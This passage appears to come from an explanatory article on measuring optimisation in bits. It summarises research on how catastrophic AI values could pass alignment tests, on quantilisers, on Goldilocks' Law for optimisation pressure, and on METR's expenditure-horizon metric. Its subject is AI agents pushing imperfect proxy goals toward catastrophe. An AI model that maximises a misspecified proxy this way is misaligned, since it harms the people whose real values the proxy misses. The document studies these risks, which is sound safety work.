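| 100 | 6.62 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A little optimisation helps people because it mostly moves probability from poor settings to good ones. More optimisation makes the crash almost certain. The divergence approaches 6.64 bits, which is also the score for a crash on the agent's ranking, because a crash initially had a 1 in 100 chance.

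The paper calls the agent's values **catastrophic** if the average value to people falls to its minimum as power grows, whatever the optimiser and starting distribution. It examines, in three settings, whether such values could pass a test of how closely they match human values, but has no single main theorem.

- **A finite world.** The test limits the share of states that the agent values differently from people. If people consider no state perfect, only a test that allows no disagreement at all excludes every catastrophic case. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one mistake is enough.
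- **A continuous world.** States are points in a box, and values vary smoothly from 0 to 1. The test allows small disagreements everywhere and larger ones in a small part of the box. However strict its limits, some catastrophic values will pass, because they can match human values almost everywhere and have a thin spike at the worst point.
- **Several things people care about.** The agent cares about all of them but may trade them off differently. A restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. If only a limited range of results is possible, values that lead to a given level of harm exist exactly when people rate some efficient compromise that badly. An efficient compromise is one where improving one thing means giving up some of another.

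These theorems prove that bad values could pass, but they don't prove that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say the spike is not a natural case. The results also concern unlimited optimisation power. If the spike covers a millionth of the starting distribution, an optimiser needs about 20 bits of optimisation to land there almost every time, whereas best-of-16 selection would land there at most 16 times in a million. A stricter test therefore raises the power at which the danger appears, but doesn't remove the danger.

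This supports the paper's interest in **quantilisers**, which choose at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best. A quantiliser that uses the top sixteenth is exactly four bits from its baseline and can't make any action more than 16 times as likely as it was under that baseline.

### Why some optimisation may beat both none and too much

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also study an agent with an imperfect goal, but ask how much information a safe goal would need. They contrast a robot with random, untrained controls, which will probably fall over and be useless but harmless, with a superintelligent robot given a random goal, which might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two cases.

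If a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold, the designer must supply at least this many bits about what people want:

bits needed ≥ KL(*t* ‖ *v*) / *a*

Here *t* is the safety threshold and *v* is roughly the value of competently pursuing a random goal. The two-outcome formula treats both as probabilities. The number *a* is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. It matters because describing one safe outcome helps a designer little if that outcome turns out to be impossible, so the goal has to cover many alternatives.

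If *t* is 0.5, *v* is 0.01 and *a* is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, less than a typical digital photograph contains. Marklund and colleagues expect far more, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. For the divergence alone to reach one terabyte, *v* would have to be about 1/2^16,000,000,000,000, so their conclusion depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare.

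The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, and that what people want is unrelated to what is achievable. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because if one outcome in a group is impossible, the others probably are too. Both versions assume that the designer sets the goal once and never corrects it.

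Their result on limited capability, which they call **Goldilocks' Law**, uses the same kind of penalty as language-model training. The agent chooses its behaviour *P* to maximise:

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

*P*₀ picks at random among the policies that would be best for someone who knew nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. Here λ multiplies the reward instead of the penalty, so a larger λ means *more* pressure. By the theorem, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ give a better result than *P*₀, which is what zero pressure gives. Unlimited pressure leads to catastrophe if the goal contains too little information, so a moderate amount is better than either extreme. Moderate pressure also does best in the railway table, at about one bit.

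The proof requires a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in *P*₀ differ in their true value. It doesn't show how to find the right λ or how large the improvement would be. A developer who can't measure what people really value would see only the agent's own average, which keeps rising, and not the peak in the last column of the railway table.

### Why capability tests don't convert into bits

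An AI agent might complete 40% of the freelance projects in a test to a professional standard. Converting this result into bits requires the chance of success without the agent's skill, which nobody knows. If the chance were one in 1,000 for every project, the two-outcome formula would give 3.0 bits per project. If it were one in a billion, the formula would give 11 bits. Sampling random files wouldn't provide a usable estimate, because practically none of them would be an acceptable video or building plan. An earlier model could serve as the baseline, but if it completed no projects, the test would set only an upper limit on its chance of success.

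A pass rate also leaves out most of the ranking, because it counts a project that barely passes the same as a superb one and a near miss the same as an empty file. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticises pass-or-fail scoring for this reason and adds that such tests often don't fully specify the budget for computing or other resources.

METR proposes measuring optimisation ability in dollars. An agent's **expenditure horizon** is the budget at which it and human experts would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the experts only on smaller budgets. For a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR estimated that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour. Six runs by AI agents had horizons between zero and about $3,000, even though some spent more than $10,000.

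Luck affected these runs as it affects best-of-N selection. Training times vary, so an agent that keeps its fastest time will seem to improve even if its changes do nothing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

An expenditure horizon compares agents with paid experts, so its baseline already contains a great deal of optimisation. It isn't measured in bits, and finding the score in bits would require knowing how often a random change to the training program makes it 1% faster.
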